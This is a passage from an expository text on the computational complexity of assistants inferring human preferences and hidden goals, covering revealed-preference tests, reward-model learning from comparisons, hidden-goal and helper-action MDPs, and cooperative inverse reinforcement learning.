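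For purchases, economists often use Afriat's efficiency index. Suppose that in the first week a principal could have bought the second week's basket for 50% of what they spent, and in the second week they could have bought the first week's basket for 60%. Each purchase suggests that they prefer the basket they bought that week, so the two purchases contradict each other. To remove the contradiction, the assistant can count a purchase as evidence only if the other basket would have cost less than some fraction $e$ of the spending. The index is the largest $e$ that works, which is 0.6 here, so the assistant has to excuse waste of up to 40% of the spending. If the purchases have to fit a strict ranking, an algorithm by Cherchye and colleagues computes the index in about $n^2 \log n$ steps for $n$ purchases. They also prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if each purchase may have its own allowance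 for waste, because the assistant then has to decide again which purchases to blame.

### Several motives

A principal's choices can be inconsistent even though the principal made no mistakes. Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, recounts an example from Luce and Raiffa. A diner picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak tartare, but steak tartare when it also offers frog's legs. Frog's legs are difficult to prepare, so a restaurant that serves them probably has a cook who can make a good steak tartare.

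In 2002, Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed describing such a person with several rankings. A list of $K$ rankings explains a record if every choice is the best option on its menu according to at least one of them. Two rankings are enough to explain the diner's choices. Deciding whether $K$ rankings can explain a record is the easy problem from the beginning of the section when $K = 1$, but Demuynck proves that it is NP-complete for every fixed $K$ of 2 or more.

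The proof for two rankings uses the three-option cycle. It starts from a variant of 3-SAT in which each clause lists three variables, and the task is to set the variables so that no clause has all three true or all three false. Each variable gets two options, $a$ and $b$, and each of its appearances in a clause gets another option, $z$. The option for the next variable in the clause is $z'$, and the third variable is followed by the first. The principal's choices are:

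| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ | $a$ |
| $a$, $b$, $z$ | $b$ |
| $b$, $z$, $z'$ | $z$ |

The principal picks $a$ over $b$ from the top menu and $b$ over $a$ from the middle one, so these two choices need different rankings. The principal also picks $b$ over $z$ from the middle menu and $z$ over $b$ from the bottom one, so those two need different rankings as well. Only two rankings are available, so the same one must explain the top and bottom menus. The variable counts as true if this is ranking 1 and false if it is ranking 2. The principal picks $z_1$ over $z_2$, $z_2$ over $z_3$, and $z_3$ over $z_1$ from the three bottom menus in a clause. No single ranking explains all three choices, so the three variables can't all have the same value. Conversely, any setting of the variables that meets this condition for every clause produces two rankings that explain the record.

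The problem is hard because the assistant doesn't know which ranking produced which choice. If the principal labelled each choice "for work" or "for myself", and each label stood for one ranking, the assistant could split the choices by label and run the quick test on each set.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that deciding whether a given number of rankings can explain a record is NP-complete. Their reduction takes a network of friends and makes a menu for each person, containing that person and everyone who isn't their friend. The principal picks that person from the menu. One ranking can explain several of these choices exactly when the people picked are all friends with one another. The smallest number of rankings needed therefore equals the smallest number of groups of mutual friends that together include everyone. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time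 method is guaranteed to do much better than putting each person in a separate group, which for the assistant means using a new ranking for every choice.

Apesteguia and Ballester show that if the assistant has seen a choice from every possible menu, trying all the possibilities takes quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial in the length of the record. But the length of that record grows exponentially with the number of options. With 15 options there are more than 32,000 menus, and the search may have to go through about $10^{170}$ collections of rankings.

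An explanation with many rankings is also useless for prediction. The assistant can write one ranking for each option, with that option at the top, and these rankings will fit any record of past choices and any choice the principal makes next.

The principal might instead apply several criteria in a fixed order. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti describe an arbitrator who first rules out any option that is worse for everyone than another, and then picks the fairest of the rest. Suppose $c$ is better for everyone than $a$, while $a$ seems fairer than $b$ and $b$ seems fairer than $c$. The arbitrator's choices then form a cycle, with $c$ picked over $a$, $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$. Demuynck finds that if the criteria always single out one option, an assistant can test in polynomial time whether two criteria explain a record of choices. With three or more criteria, the problem is NP-complete.

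### Comparisons with arbitrary errors

An assistant that learns a reward from comparisons usually describes each option by its features, so that it can also judge options it has never seen. Suppose the reward of an option $x$ is a weighted sum $w \cdot \varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ lists the features and $w$ their weights. A principal who makes no errors prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when

$$w \cdot (\varphi(x) - \varphi(y)) > 0$$

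Someone who picks a train that costs 40 euros more and takes two hours less values the two hours at more than 40 euros. Each comparison is a point given by the difference between the two options' features, labelled with the option the person chose. The weights the person puts on the features define a halfspace, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. If some weights fit every comparison, a linear program finds such weights in polynomial time.

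Now suppose some weights fit 99% of the comparisons, and the other 1% can be wrong in any pattern. *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2006) proves that finding weights that fit even 51% is NP-hard. Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved this independently. The result still holds if 99% is replaced by any fixed percentage below 100, and 51% by any fixed percentage above 50. The strongest earlier result only ruled out a guarantee of more than 84/85 of the best possible fit. Reaching about half is trivial, because either a given set of weights or its negative fits at least half of the comparisons.

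These theorems are about labelled points in general but also apply to comparisons. A choice between an item and nothing can produce any labelled point, and a feature that all items share lets the boundary lie anywhere.

The problem remains hard even when the principal's wants are simple. Suppose a principal accepts a flight exactly when it is direct, refundable and leaves after nine. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, prove that it is NP-hard to find feature weights that fit 51% of the answers, even if a checklist like this fits 99% of them. Bhattacharyya et al., in *Hardness of Learning Noisy Halfspaces Using Polynomial Thresholds*, extend this result to assistants that can also weight products of up to any fixed number of features.

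These results don't cover an assistant that can use any kind of predictor, such as a neural network. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reports that no NP-hardness result is known for such methods, but it proves a similar limit under a different assumption. The assumption is about large random systems of equations, each stating whether the sum of a few bits is odd or even. It says that no fast algorithm can certify that every assignment of values to the bits violates nearly half of the equations.

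The pattern of the errors matters more than their number. If every answer has the same 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the question, polynomial-time methods can still learn good weights. In an intermediate case, the chance of an error varies between questions but never exceeds 30%. Known polynomial-time methods then guarantee only an error rate of about 30%, even if the principal is wrong just 1% of the time. *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) proves that a large class of efficient methods, which use the data only through averages, can't guarantee an error rate close to the best achievable.

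In practice, most reward learning assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which errors are random and more likely when the options are close in value:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-w \cdot (\varphi(x) - \varphi(y)))}$$

This is noisy rationality with two options, with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights $w$. To find the weights that make the answers most probable, the assistant minimizes the sum of $\log(1 + \exp(-w \cdot d))$ over all comparisons, where $d$ is the chosen option's features minus the rejected option's. Each term is convex in the weights, so the sum is too, and standard methods find the minimum quickly.

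This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems. The assistant can quickly fit the model to any set of choices, but the result may be poor if the principal's errors don't follow the model. Suppose the principal compares written answers, and the only feature is length. In nine comparisons they prefer an answer that is one page longer, and in the tenth they reject one that is 100 pages longer. A positive weight on length matches nine of the ten choices. But the length difference in the tenth is so large that it dominates the total penalty, so the weight that minimizes the penalty is negative and matches only that choice. With one feature the assistant could try both signs, but with thousands of features, no fast method is guaranteed to find much better weights whenever they exist.

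The tenth answer in this example may not be a mistake. The principal may like detail but not want to read 100 extra pages, and a single weight on length can't express that. Preferences that the assistant's reward function can't represent affect learning in the same way as arbitrary errors, so the hardness theorems are relevant even if nobody is trying to mislead the assistant.

AI developers use the same penalty to train reward models on human comparisons. A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. The penalty is convex in the scores but not in the network's internal weights, so training is guaranteed to find the minimum only if the developer keeps the features fixed and trains just the final layer. Still, reward models do much better than the worst case. OpenAI's InstructGPT team reported in 2022 that its reward models predicted about 70% of the choices made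 by people whose comparisons were not in the training data. People agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

This is good evidence that ordinary comparisons are unlike the hard instances in the proofs, but it doesn't show that people's errors are independent. If most people favour answers that sound confident, a reward model will learn to score those answers higher, and this will make it better at predicting their choices. More comparisons from the same people won't correct this, because we can't tell wants from mistakes by behaviour alone.

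### A principal who can't work out what they prefer

MacIver, in *NP-hardness in preference elicitation*, argues that someone may have inconsistent preferences simply because thinking takes effort. Suppose a principal can choose among three offers:

- **A:** $100 for certain.
- **B:** $200 if one particular setting of the variables satisfies a long logical formula.
- **C:** $210 if any setting satisfies it.

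Checking one setting takes a minute, but solving the formula might take years. Suppose the setting in B satisfies the formula, but the principal doesn't know this yet. Given A and B, they check the setting and take B. Given B and C, they take C without checking, because C pays more whenever B pays. Given A and C, they take the $100, because finding out whether C pays isn't worth the effort. So they prefer C to B, B to A, and A to C.

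If all three offers are available, the principal checks the setting in B, discovers that C pays, and takes C. Without B, they take A. Like the frog's legs on the menu, B is an option the principal learns from but doesn't choose.

The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that other people can exploit them. Someone who prefers C to B, B to A and A to C should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and would end up with the original offer and less money. MacIver (2016), in *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, replies that keeping all one's preferences consistent can require solving NP-hard problems, and the effort may outweigh the losses from occasionally being exploited. People can also stop trading once they notice what is happening. In the three-offer example, the scheme works for at most one full round. A principal who starts with C and hasn't checked the setting may pay to swap C for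 A, A for B, and B for C. But they have to check the setting before taking B, so by the end they know that C pays and won't give it up again.

The cycle also looks less irrational if the effort of thinking counts as part of the outcome, as it does in the decision theory of *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011). The principal then prefers an easy $100 to years of work for a possible $210. An assistant that could easily solve the formula would be wrong to conclude that the principal doesn't want C.

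Everyday decisions can be this hard too. An investor who picks one of two options for each of 100 assets has $2^{100}$ possible portfolios. If the investor's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each asset, they can decide about each asset on its own. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) proves that, for investors who don't mind which asset their income comes from, maximizing expected utility is NP-hard for every utility function that isn't such a sum. This includes anyone who cares about total income and dislikes risk.

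Camara also proves, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that for many objectives no fast method can both guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value and make choices that fit some expected utility function. A principal who decides quickly and well may therefore look inconsistent, and an assistant that fits a single utility function to their choices will misread them. Another of Camara's theorems, about people who care where their income comes from, assumed a version of ETH and now needs a new proof.

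MacIver (2014) points out in *Order dependence in preference elicitation* that these inconsistencies also make the principal's answers depend on the order of the questions. If an assistant first asks the principal to choose between A and C, it will record a preference for A. If it asks about A and B first, the principal checks the setting and will then choose C over A.

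## How hard is it to help someone whose goal is hidden?

An assistant can know exactly how a principal would behave under every possible goal and still not know how to help, because it has to start acting before it knows which goal the principal has. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) formalises this problem as a hidden-goal MDP.

At the start of a session, the principal picks a goal from a finite list, and the assistant knows how likely each goal is. The two then take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. It sees every state and action, so only the goal is hidden, and the goal doesn't change during the session. A fixed policy $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ gives the probability that a principal with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The assistant knows this policy, which need not be sensible. Unlike a real person, who might adapt to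 the assistant, the principal always follows the same policy. The assistant tries to maximize the principal's expected total reward over a given number of steps.

If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP in which the principal's reactions are part of the transition probabilities. That problem is tractable when all the states are listed. With 50 possible goals, there are 50 such MDPs, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in. Its best action depends on the whole history of the session, because every earlier click is evidence about the goal.

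### A hidden clause

A hidden-goal MDP is a POMDP whose hidden part is the principal's goal. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) prove in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that planning a limited number of steps ahead in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, as it is for POMDPs in general, even though the goal never changes and the principal's actions keep providing evidence about it. The problem remains PSPACE-complete when every action has a deterministic effect, because the principal can still act at random. For POMDPs in which nothing is random, it is only NP-complete.

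Like the proof about nested beliefs, this proof starts from formulas of the form "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that for every $x_3$…", here followed by a list of clauses that must all be true. It turns each formula into a session in which every clause is an equally likely goal for the principal. The principal sets $x_1$ by tossing a coin, the assistant chooses $x_2$, the principal tosses a coin for $x_3$, and so on. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if the principal's clause is true at the end and 0 otherwise.

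With two variables, the clauses might be "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not-$x_1$ or not-$x_2$". The assistant can satisfy both by setting $x_2$ to the opposite of $x_1$, so it earns 1 whichever clause the principal wants. In general, the assistant can guarantee that it earns 1 exactly when the formula is true. If the formula is false, whatever the assistant does, some sequence of coin tosses leaves a clause false, and the principal might want that clause.

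This result holds even in small worlds. The state records only which variable comes next and whether the hidden clause is already true, so a formula with 300 variables needs 602 states. Helping with one known clause would be trivial, but the problem is hard because the assistant has to prepare for every clause at once.

Nearly optimal help is also hard to compute. If each clause has three different variables, an assistant that chooses by coin toss earns an average reward of 7/8. If the assistant sets every variable while the principal just waits, its expected reward is the fraction of clauses it satisfies. Håstad's theorem on 3-SAT then implies that no polynomial-time assistant can guarantee more than 7/8 of the best possible reward unless P = NP.

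Fern and Tadepalli call these instances "quite pathological". The principal's coin tosses are the same for every goal, so they give the assistant no evidence about which one the principal has. The assistant sees when the hidden clause becomes true, but by then there is nothing left to do. By contrast, someone looking for a tax form behaves very differently from someone looking for photos, so their behavior is evidence about their goal.

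### Behaviour that reveals the goal

In *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) work out how much it helps if the possible cases look different. A latent MDP has the same structure as a hidden-goal MDP: one of $L$ MDPs is drawn at random at the start of each session, and the agent can't see which. They call the MDPs $\delta$-separated if, for every state and action, any two of them differ by at least $\delta$ in the probability of some event at the next step.

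Their planning method considers every possible history of the first $W$ steps. After that, it acts as if the most probable MDP were the true one. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best value, it needs

$$W \approx \frac{2}{\delta^2} \ln \frac{L}{\epsilon}$$

and its running time grows as $(SA)^W$, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. For a fixed $\delta$ this is quasi-polynomial, which is far better than anything known for the general problem. It is still impractical. With ten goals, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, $W$ is about 55, and 100 combinations of state and action give about $10^{110}$ histories.

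Nearly all of that computation goes into acting well before the goal is clear. An assistant that watched for 55 steps without acting would know the goal with about 99% probability, with almost no computation, and could then solve a single ordinary MDP. It would lose little by waiting in a session of thousands of steps, but most searches for a folder end long before step 55.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can run in time polynomial in all the relevant quantities, including $1/\delta$ and $1/\epsilon$, unless P = NP. A sharper lower bound nearly matches their method's running time, but its proof assumed ETH, and the bound now needs a new proof.

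### Help the principal can refuse

Fern and Tadepalli instead restrict what the assistant can do. In a helper-action MDP, the assistant makes one suggestion, such as a shortcut to a folder, before each of the principal's actions. Which actions the principal finds acceptable depends on the state and the goal. If the suggested action is acceptable, the principal takes it and the assistant receives a reward of 1. Otherwise the assistant receives nothing, and the principal takes an acceptable action instead. Only the action the principal takes affects what happens next, so a rejected suggestion has no effect on the rest of the session.

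Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete. In the proof, random events in the world replace the principal's coin tosses, and the assistant suggests values for the other variables. The principal accepts every suggestion except possibly the last, which they refuse if their clause is false. An assistant with 150 variables to set will therefore have at least 149 suggestions accepted, even if it chooses them at random, and the only hard part is deciding whether it can guarantee that the last one is accepted too.

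This leaves room for a simple rule that does nearly as well as possible. An assistant that knew the goal would never have a suggestion refused, so the regret compared with such an assistant is the number of refusals. The rule keeps a list $C$ of the goals that the principal's behaviour hasn't ruled out. In state $s$ it suggests the action

$$\arg\max_a \; p\big(C \cap G(s,a)\big)$$

where $G(s,a)$ is the set of goals for which action $a$ is acceptable, and $p$ is the total probability those goals had at the start. In other words, the assistant makes the suggestion that is acceptable for the largest share of the remaining goals. The rule is short-sighted because it ignores what the assistant might learn from the answer.

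Each refusal at least halves the total probability of the goals still on the list. Suppose the assistant suggests $a$, and the principal refuses and does $b$. This rules out every goal for which $a$ is acceptable, because a principal with such a goal would have said yes, and every goal for which $b$ is not acceptable. If the goals for which $a$ is acceptable held at least half of the remaining probability, at least half is now gone. If they held less than half, then so did the goals for which $b$ is acceptable, because the rule picks the action acceptable for the most probability. Only goals for which $b$ is acceptable remain on the list, so less than half of the probability is left.

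After $k$ refusals, the goals on the list had a total starting probability of at most $2^{-k}$. The true goal $g$ is always among them, so $p(g) \le 2^{-k}$, which means that $k$ is at most $\log_2 (1/p(g))$. Averaging over the goals gives

$$\text{expected refusals} \le \sum_g p(g) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(g)}$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of the goal distribution, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers the principal would need, on average, to tell the assistant the goal outright.

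With 1,024 equally likely folders, the entropy is 10, so the principal never refuses more than 10 suggestions. This holds for sessions of any length, in both random and predictable worlds. If the principal wants the Taxes folder 90% of the time and is equally likely to want any of the other 1,023 the rest of the time, the bound on the average number of refusals falls to about 1.5.

No assistant can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the 1,024 folders are at the bottom of a tree in which every folder above them contains two others. At each of the ten levels, the principal is equally likely to go left or right, so every suggestion has a 50% chance of being wrong, and any policy averages 5 refusals. Fern and Tadepalli leave open where the worst-case average lies between 5 and 10, inclusive.

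The guarantee depends on the principal never refusing a good suggestion by mistake. A principal who mistakenly refuses one good suggestion in 50 has about an even chance of doing so within the first 35, and the rule then permanently removes the true goal from the list. The list must also be short enough for the assistant to go through. If the goal can be any combination of 300 files, as in the folder puzzle, the bound is only 300 refusals, but finding even one combination that fits the principal's behaviour can be NP-hard.

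### A wrong idea of what is likely

The assistant may start with the wrong probabilities. If it uses $q(g)$ when the true distribution is $p(g)$, Fern and Tadepalli prove that the bound on the average number of refusals becomes the entropy of $p$ plus

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_g p(g) \log_2 \frac{p(g)}{q(g)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. Suppose the principal wants Taxes 90% of the time, but the assistant treats all 1,024 folders as equally likely. The divergence is about 8.5, which raises the bound from 1.5 to 10. An assistant that knows nothing about the principal's habits can still rely on a bound of 10 by treating all folders as equally likely.

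Overconfidence can be worse. An assistant that gives the true goal a probability of one in a million may face 19 refusals. If it gives the true goal a probability of zero, for instance because the principal has just created the folder, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

### When the best help is easy to compute

The number of acceptable actions turns out to matter a great deal. Fern and Tadepalli's results for helper-action MDPs are:

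| Acceptable actions per state and goal | World | What the assistant optimizes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Random or deterministic | Average refusals | The short-sighted rule is optimal |
| One | Deterministic | Worst-case refusals | Polynomial |
| At most $k$, for a fixed $k \ge 2$ | Deterministic | Worst-case refusals | NP-complete |
| At most $k$, for a fixed $k \ge 2$ | Deterministic | Average refusals | NP-hard |
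| No limit | Random | Average refusals | PSPACE-complete |

A principal with only one acceptable action takes it whatever the assistant suggests. The suggestion then affects neither what happens next nor what the assistant learns, so the assistant gains nothing by looking ahead.

In a deterministic world, the assistant can also calculate the smallest worst-case number of refusals it may have to accept from such a principal. It draws a tree of the paths to all the goals and gives each endpoint a rank of 0. Every other point gets the highest rank among its branches, plus 1 if two or more branches tie for the highest. The rank of the starting point is the worst-case number of refusals.

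In the small folder tree, Finance and Travel each contain two possible targets, so they have rank 1 and the top folder has rank 2. A full binary tree with 1,024 targets has rank 10. But if each folder contains one target and one subfolder, the rank is 1 however many targets there are. The assistant keeps suggesting the subfolder, and the first refusal reveals the target.

If two actions are acceptable to the principal, a suggestion can influence which one they take, and early suggestions affect later ones. In the doorman game, a test domain, an assistant opens doors for someone crossing a grid of rooms, who often has two equally short routes. On one small map that Fern and Tadepalli analyze, a good first suggestion leads to at most one refusal, while first suggesting a move to the right can lead to two.

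The NP-hardness proof again uses clauses as goals, but now the assistant sets all the variables. It can avoid every refusal exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise the worst case is a single refusal. The problem is in NP because the assistant's plan needs to branch over the principal's alternatives only after a refusal, and a good policy leads to few enough refusals that the whole plan has polynomial size.

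### Doors, recipes and folders

For practical use, Fern and colleagues replace the list of possible goals with ordinary Bayesian updating, which tolerates mistakes. The assistant starts by assuming that the principal is noisily rational and adjusts this model as it watches. It then scores each action by

$$\sum_g P(g \mid \text{history})\, Q_g(s,a)$$

where $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of the action if the goal is $g$ and the assistant knows it from then on. This approximation, known as QMDP, requires solving only one ordinary MDP per goal. It treats all uncertainty about the goal as if it will disappear after one step, so the assistant sees no value in actions that merely gather information. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) extends the same approximation to people who adapt to the assistant.

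Fern and colleagues tested simplified versions of this method with 12 computer science graduate students. In the doorman game, the students crossed a grid of 49 rooms to fetch something such as wood or gold. They had to open a door before every move, and the assistant could open one for them. Using the better version, the assistant saved 55% of the actions that a perfect player would have needed without help. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%. One that knew the goal would have saved only 78%, because the player always had to open the first door.

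Some students stuck to a fixed route whichever doors the assistant opened. The theory excludes this behaviour because it assumes a principal will accept any suggestion as good as their own plan. The savings were still about 50% when players took routes that weren't the shortest.

Fern and colleagues also used simulated players to test how much more an assistant could help by planning further ahead. Looking up to three moves ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. The gain would probably be smaller with real players, because the simulated ones followed exactly the model that the assistant used to predict them.

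In the kitchen game, the students cooked one of eight recipes, and the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients. The bound on refusals doesn't apply here, because the assistant was allowed several actions in a row and the students couldn't ignore what it had done. The assistant still saved 64% of the actions, and looking ahead made no significant difference.

The folder experiment used records of 810 real requests to open or save a file among 226 folders. An existing program, the folder predictor, offered three folders and opened the first one automatically. It reduced the average number of clicks from 2.6 with the Windows default to 1.37. Fern and colleagues made new suggestions after every click and gave all 226 folders some probability, including ones the person had never used. Together these changes cut the average by a further 10%, to 1.23. However, the person was simulated and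 accepted every suggestion that shortened the route to the folder.

In all three experiments, the assistant had a complete list of possible goals, and people's first few actions usually narrowed it down quickly. The results are good evidence that the PSPACE-hard cases are atypical of such tasks. They provide much less evidence about open-ended work, where nobody can list the goals in advance.

### When wrong help has a price

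The short-sighted rule's good results depend above all on the assumption that wrong help does no harm. In the doorman game, opening the wrong door was no worse than doing nothing, so the assistant never chose to do nothing. In the folder experiment, Fern and colleagues counted clicks but not the time it takes to read and reject three suggestions. In the kitchen, they didn't let the assistant pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could undo that.

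Later models often drop the assumption. *NOPA* (2023) describes a household assistant that is penalized for each action it takes, so doing nothing can be its best choice.

The guarantee is still useful if each refused suggestion carries a small fixed penalty $c$ for the principal. The assistant then loses $1 + c$ per refusal compared with one that knows the goal, so with 1,024 equally likely folders its total loss is at most $10(1+c)$. An assistant that never suggests anything loses 100 over 100 steps, so the rule is guaranteed to do better as long as $c$ is below 9. If the principal only has to close an unwanted window, $c$ might be 1 or 2. If a wrong guess deletes a file and $c$ is 1,000, the guarantee allows a loss of 10,010, and the file may be gone before the principal can refuse.

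## How hard is it when the person and the assistant adapt to each other?

In a hidden-goal MDP, the principal's habits stay the same whatever the assistant does. But real people know when they have help, and may act slightly inefficiently to make their goal obvious. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with the assistance game, which it calls CIRL.

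An assistance game is an MDP with two players. The transition probabilities and the reward $R(s,a_H,a_A;\theta)$ depend on both the principal's action $a_H$ and the assistant's action $a_A$. The parameter $\theta$ represents what the principal wants. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the principal sees its value. At every step, both players see the state, act, and then see what the other did. They always receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

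Because the principal and the assistant share a reward, the principal has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the principal makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. A principal who ignored the assistant would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one item of each kind, worth 1. The assistant would then infer that the principal prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, although 50 of each kind would be worth 50. By making one of each instead, the principal gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the best pair of policies, the principal does this whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), whereas a principal who ignored the assistant would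 do it only at exactly 0.5.

Standard IRL assumes that the principal ignores the assistant, but a principal who wants help has reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while one who was trying to teach also visited other good spots. The assistant did better after the teaching demonstration.

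### Planning for two

Finding the best pair of policies means planning for two agents who know different things. The general problem is a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), where each agent makes its own partial observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that planning a limited number of steps ahead is NEXP-complete even with two agents. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. They also expect any algorithm to take doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

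Their proof uses a tiling puzzle, which consists of the size of a square grid, a list of tile types, and rules about which tiles may be next to each other. The task is to decide whether tiles can fill the grid without breaking the rules. A grid with $2^{20}$ squares on each side has about a trillion squares, but writing down its side length takes only 21 binary digits.

In the corresponding game, 80 coin tosses pick two squares of this grid. Each agent sees the position of one square and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if the two tiles break a rule, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of not losing a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. A policy for this 80-step game is a table with a trillion entries, one for each square.

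### A coordinator who doesn't know the secret

Assistance games are easier because they contain only one secret, $\theta$, and it never changes. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, provide the method for exploiting this. In their small example, two agents each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each then chooses a bit. Each agent has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. The method introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only the shared bit and gives each agent a rule for responding to its private bit. Each agent has 4 possible rules, so there are 16 pairs of rules. The coordinator can find the best pair separately for each value of the shared bit, which takes 32 comparisons in total. The agents can do equally well without a coordinator by agreeing on its choices in advance.

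Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the idea to assistance games. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The coordinator looks at the state and all past actions, which both players have seen, but doesn't know $\theta$.
2. The coordinator gives the principal a rule that lists an action for every possible $\theta$. The assistant has no private information, so the coordinator just gives it an action.
3. The principal looks up the true $\theta$ in the rule and takes the action listed there.
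4. The coordinator sees this action and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each $\theta$.

This is a POMDP with a single planner. Each of its states combines a visible state with a value of $\theta$, so it has only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ states, where $|S|$ is the number of visible states and $|\Theta|$ the number of possible rewards. In a general Dec-POMDP, the state would also have to include each agent's history of private observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Because the coordinator has exactly the same information as the assistant, the assistant can act optimally using only the current visible state and its belief about $\theta$.

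The price of the reduction is a huge set of actions. The coordinator has to choose one of the principal's actions for every possible reward, and then an action for the assistant, which makes

$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A_A|$$

combinations. With 5 actions for each player and 10 possible rewards, there are $5^{10} \cdot 5 = 48{,}828{,}125$ choices at every step.

### Letting the principal choose

Nearly all of these choices are unnecessary. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, plan backwards from the last step, as standard POMDP methods do. A plan $\sigma$ for the assistant consists of a first action $a_A$ and, for each action $a_H$ that the principal might take, a follow-up plan $v(a_H)$. The value of the plan when the state is $s$ and the principal wants $\theta$ is

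$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s,\theta) + \gamma \max_{a_H} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_H,a_A)\; \alpha_{v(a_H)}(s',\theta)$$

The maximum over $a_H$ replaces the coordinator's search through rules. By this point, the plan already fixes how the assistant will respond to each of the principal's actions. What the principal would do if they wanted soup therefore doesn't affect the outcome if they want a sandwich, so the best action for each $\theta$ can be found separately. In the example with 10 rewards, that means comparing 5 actions 10 times instead of going through 9,765,625 rules. The result is still optimal because the best action for every $\theta$ also gives the best average over all of them.

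Malik and colleagues tested their method on a cooking game in which the assistant doesn't know which recipe the principal wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while theirs solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

Their solutions also show what the players gain by adapting. In one game the principal wants either a sandwich, made from two portions of bread and one of meat, or a soup, made from one portion of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Under the best pair of policies, a principal who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste time if the principal were cooking alone, but here the assistant can infer from it that the principal doesn't want soup. With these policies, the pair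 always made the right dish. When the principal cooked as if alone and the assistant used IRL, they failed up to half the time.

These numbers hold only if the principal follows the coordinator's rules. A person can't be programmed to do that, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption clearly infeasible. Malik and colleagues relax it a little. Their method also works for a noisily rational principal, as long as the probability of each action depends only on the actions' values, including the value of the assistant's later help. In their simulations with four recipes, pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the principal taught the assistant, even if the principal was noisy. When the principal didn't teach, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational principal and 40% with a noisy one. A small pilot study suggested that real people teach to some extent,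 but Malik and colleagues describe it as very preliminary.

The remaining planning problem is still hard. If the assistant and the principal have 5 actions each, there are 5 possible plans for the last step, 15,625 for the last two and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for the last three. POMDP methods discard most of these as they go, but nobody can guarantee that few will remain. In the cooking game, going from two ingredients to three raised the solving time to five seconds.

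Accepting a slightly worse plan may not make the computation easier either. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value for POMDPs in general. The theorem doesn't settle whether the POMDPs that come from assistance games are easier to approximate.

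### Agreeing on a code

The question has a sharper answer for a much simpler assistance game. Suppose a principal has six kinds of task, all equally common, and can signal to the assistant only by tapping once or twice. The assistant then opens one of three workspaces. The first has the files for tasks 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second for tasks 1, 2 and 5, and the third for tasks 3, 4 and 6. The two players must agree on a code that assigns a number of taps to each task and a workspace to each number of taps.

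The best code uses the second and third workspaces, which together serve all six tasks. An obvious approach, starting with the most useful workspace, serves only five. One tap then opens the first workspace, which serves four tasks, and any workspace assigned to two taps adds only one more.

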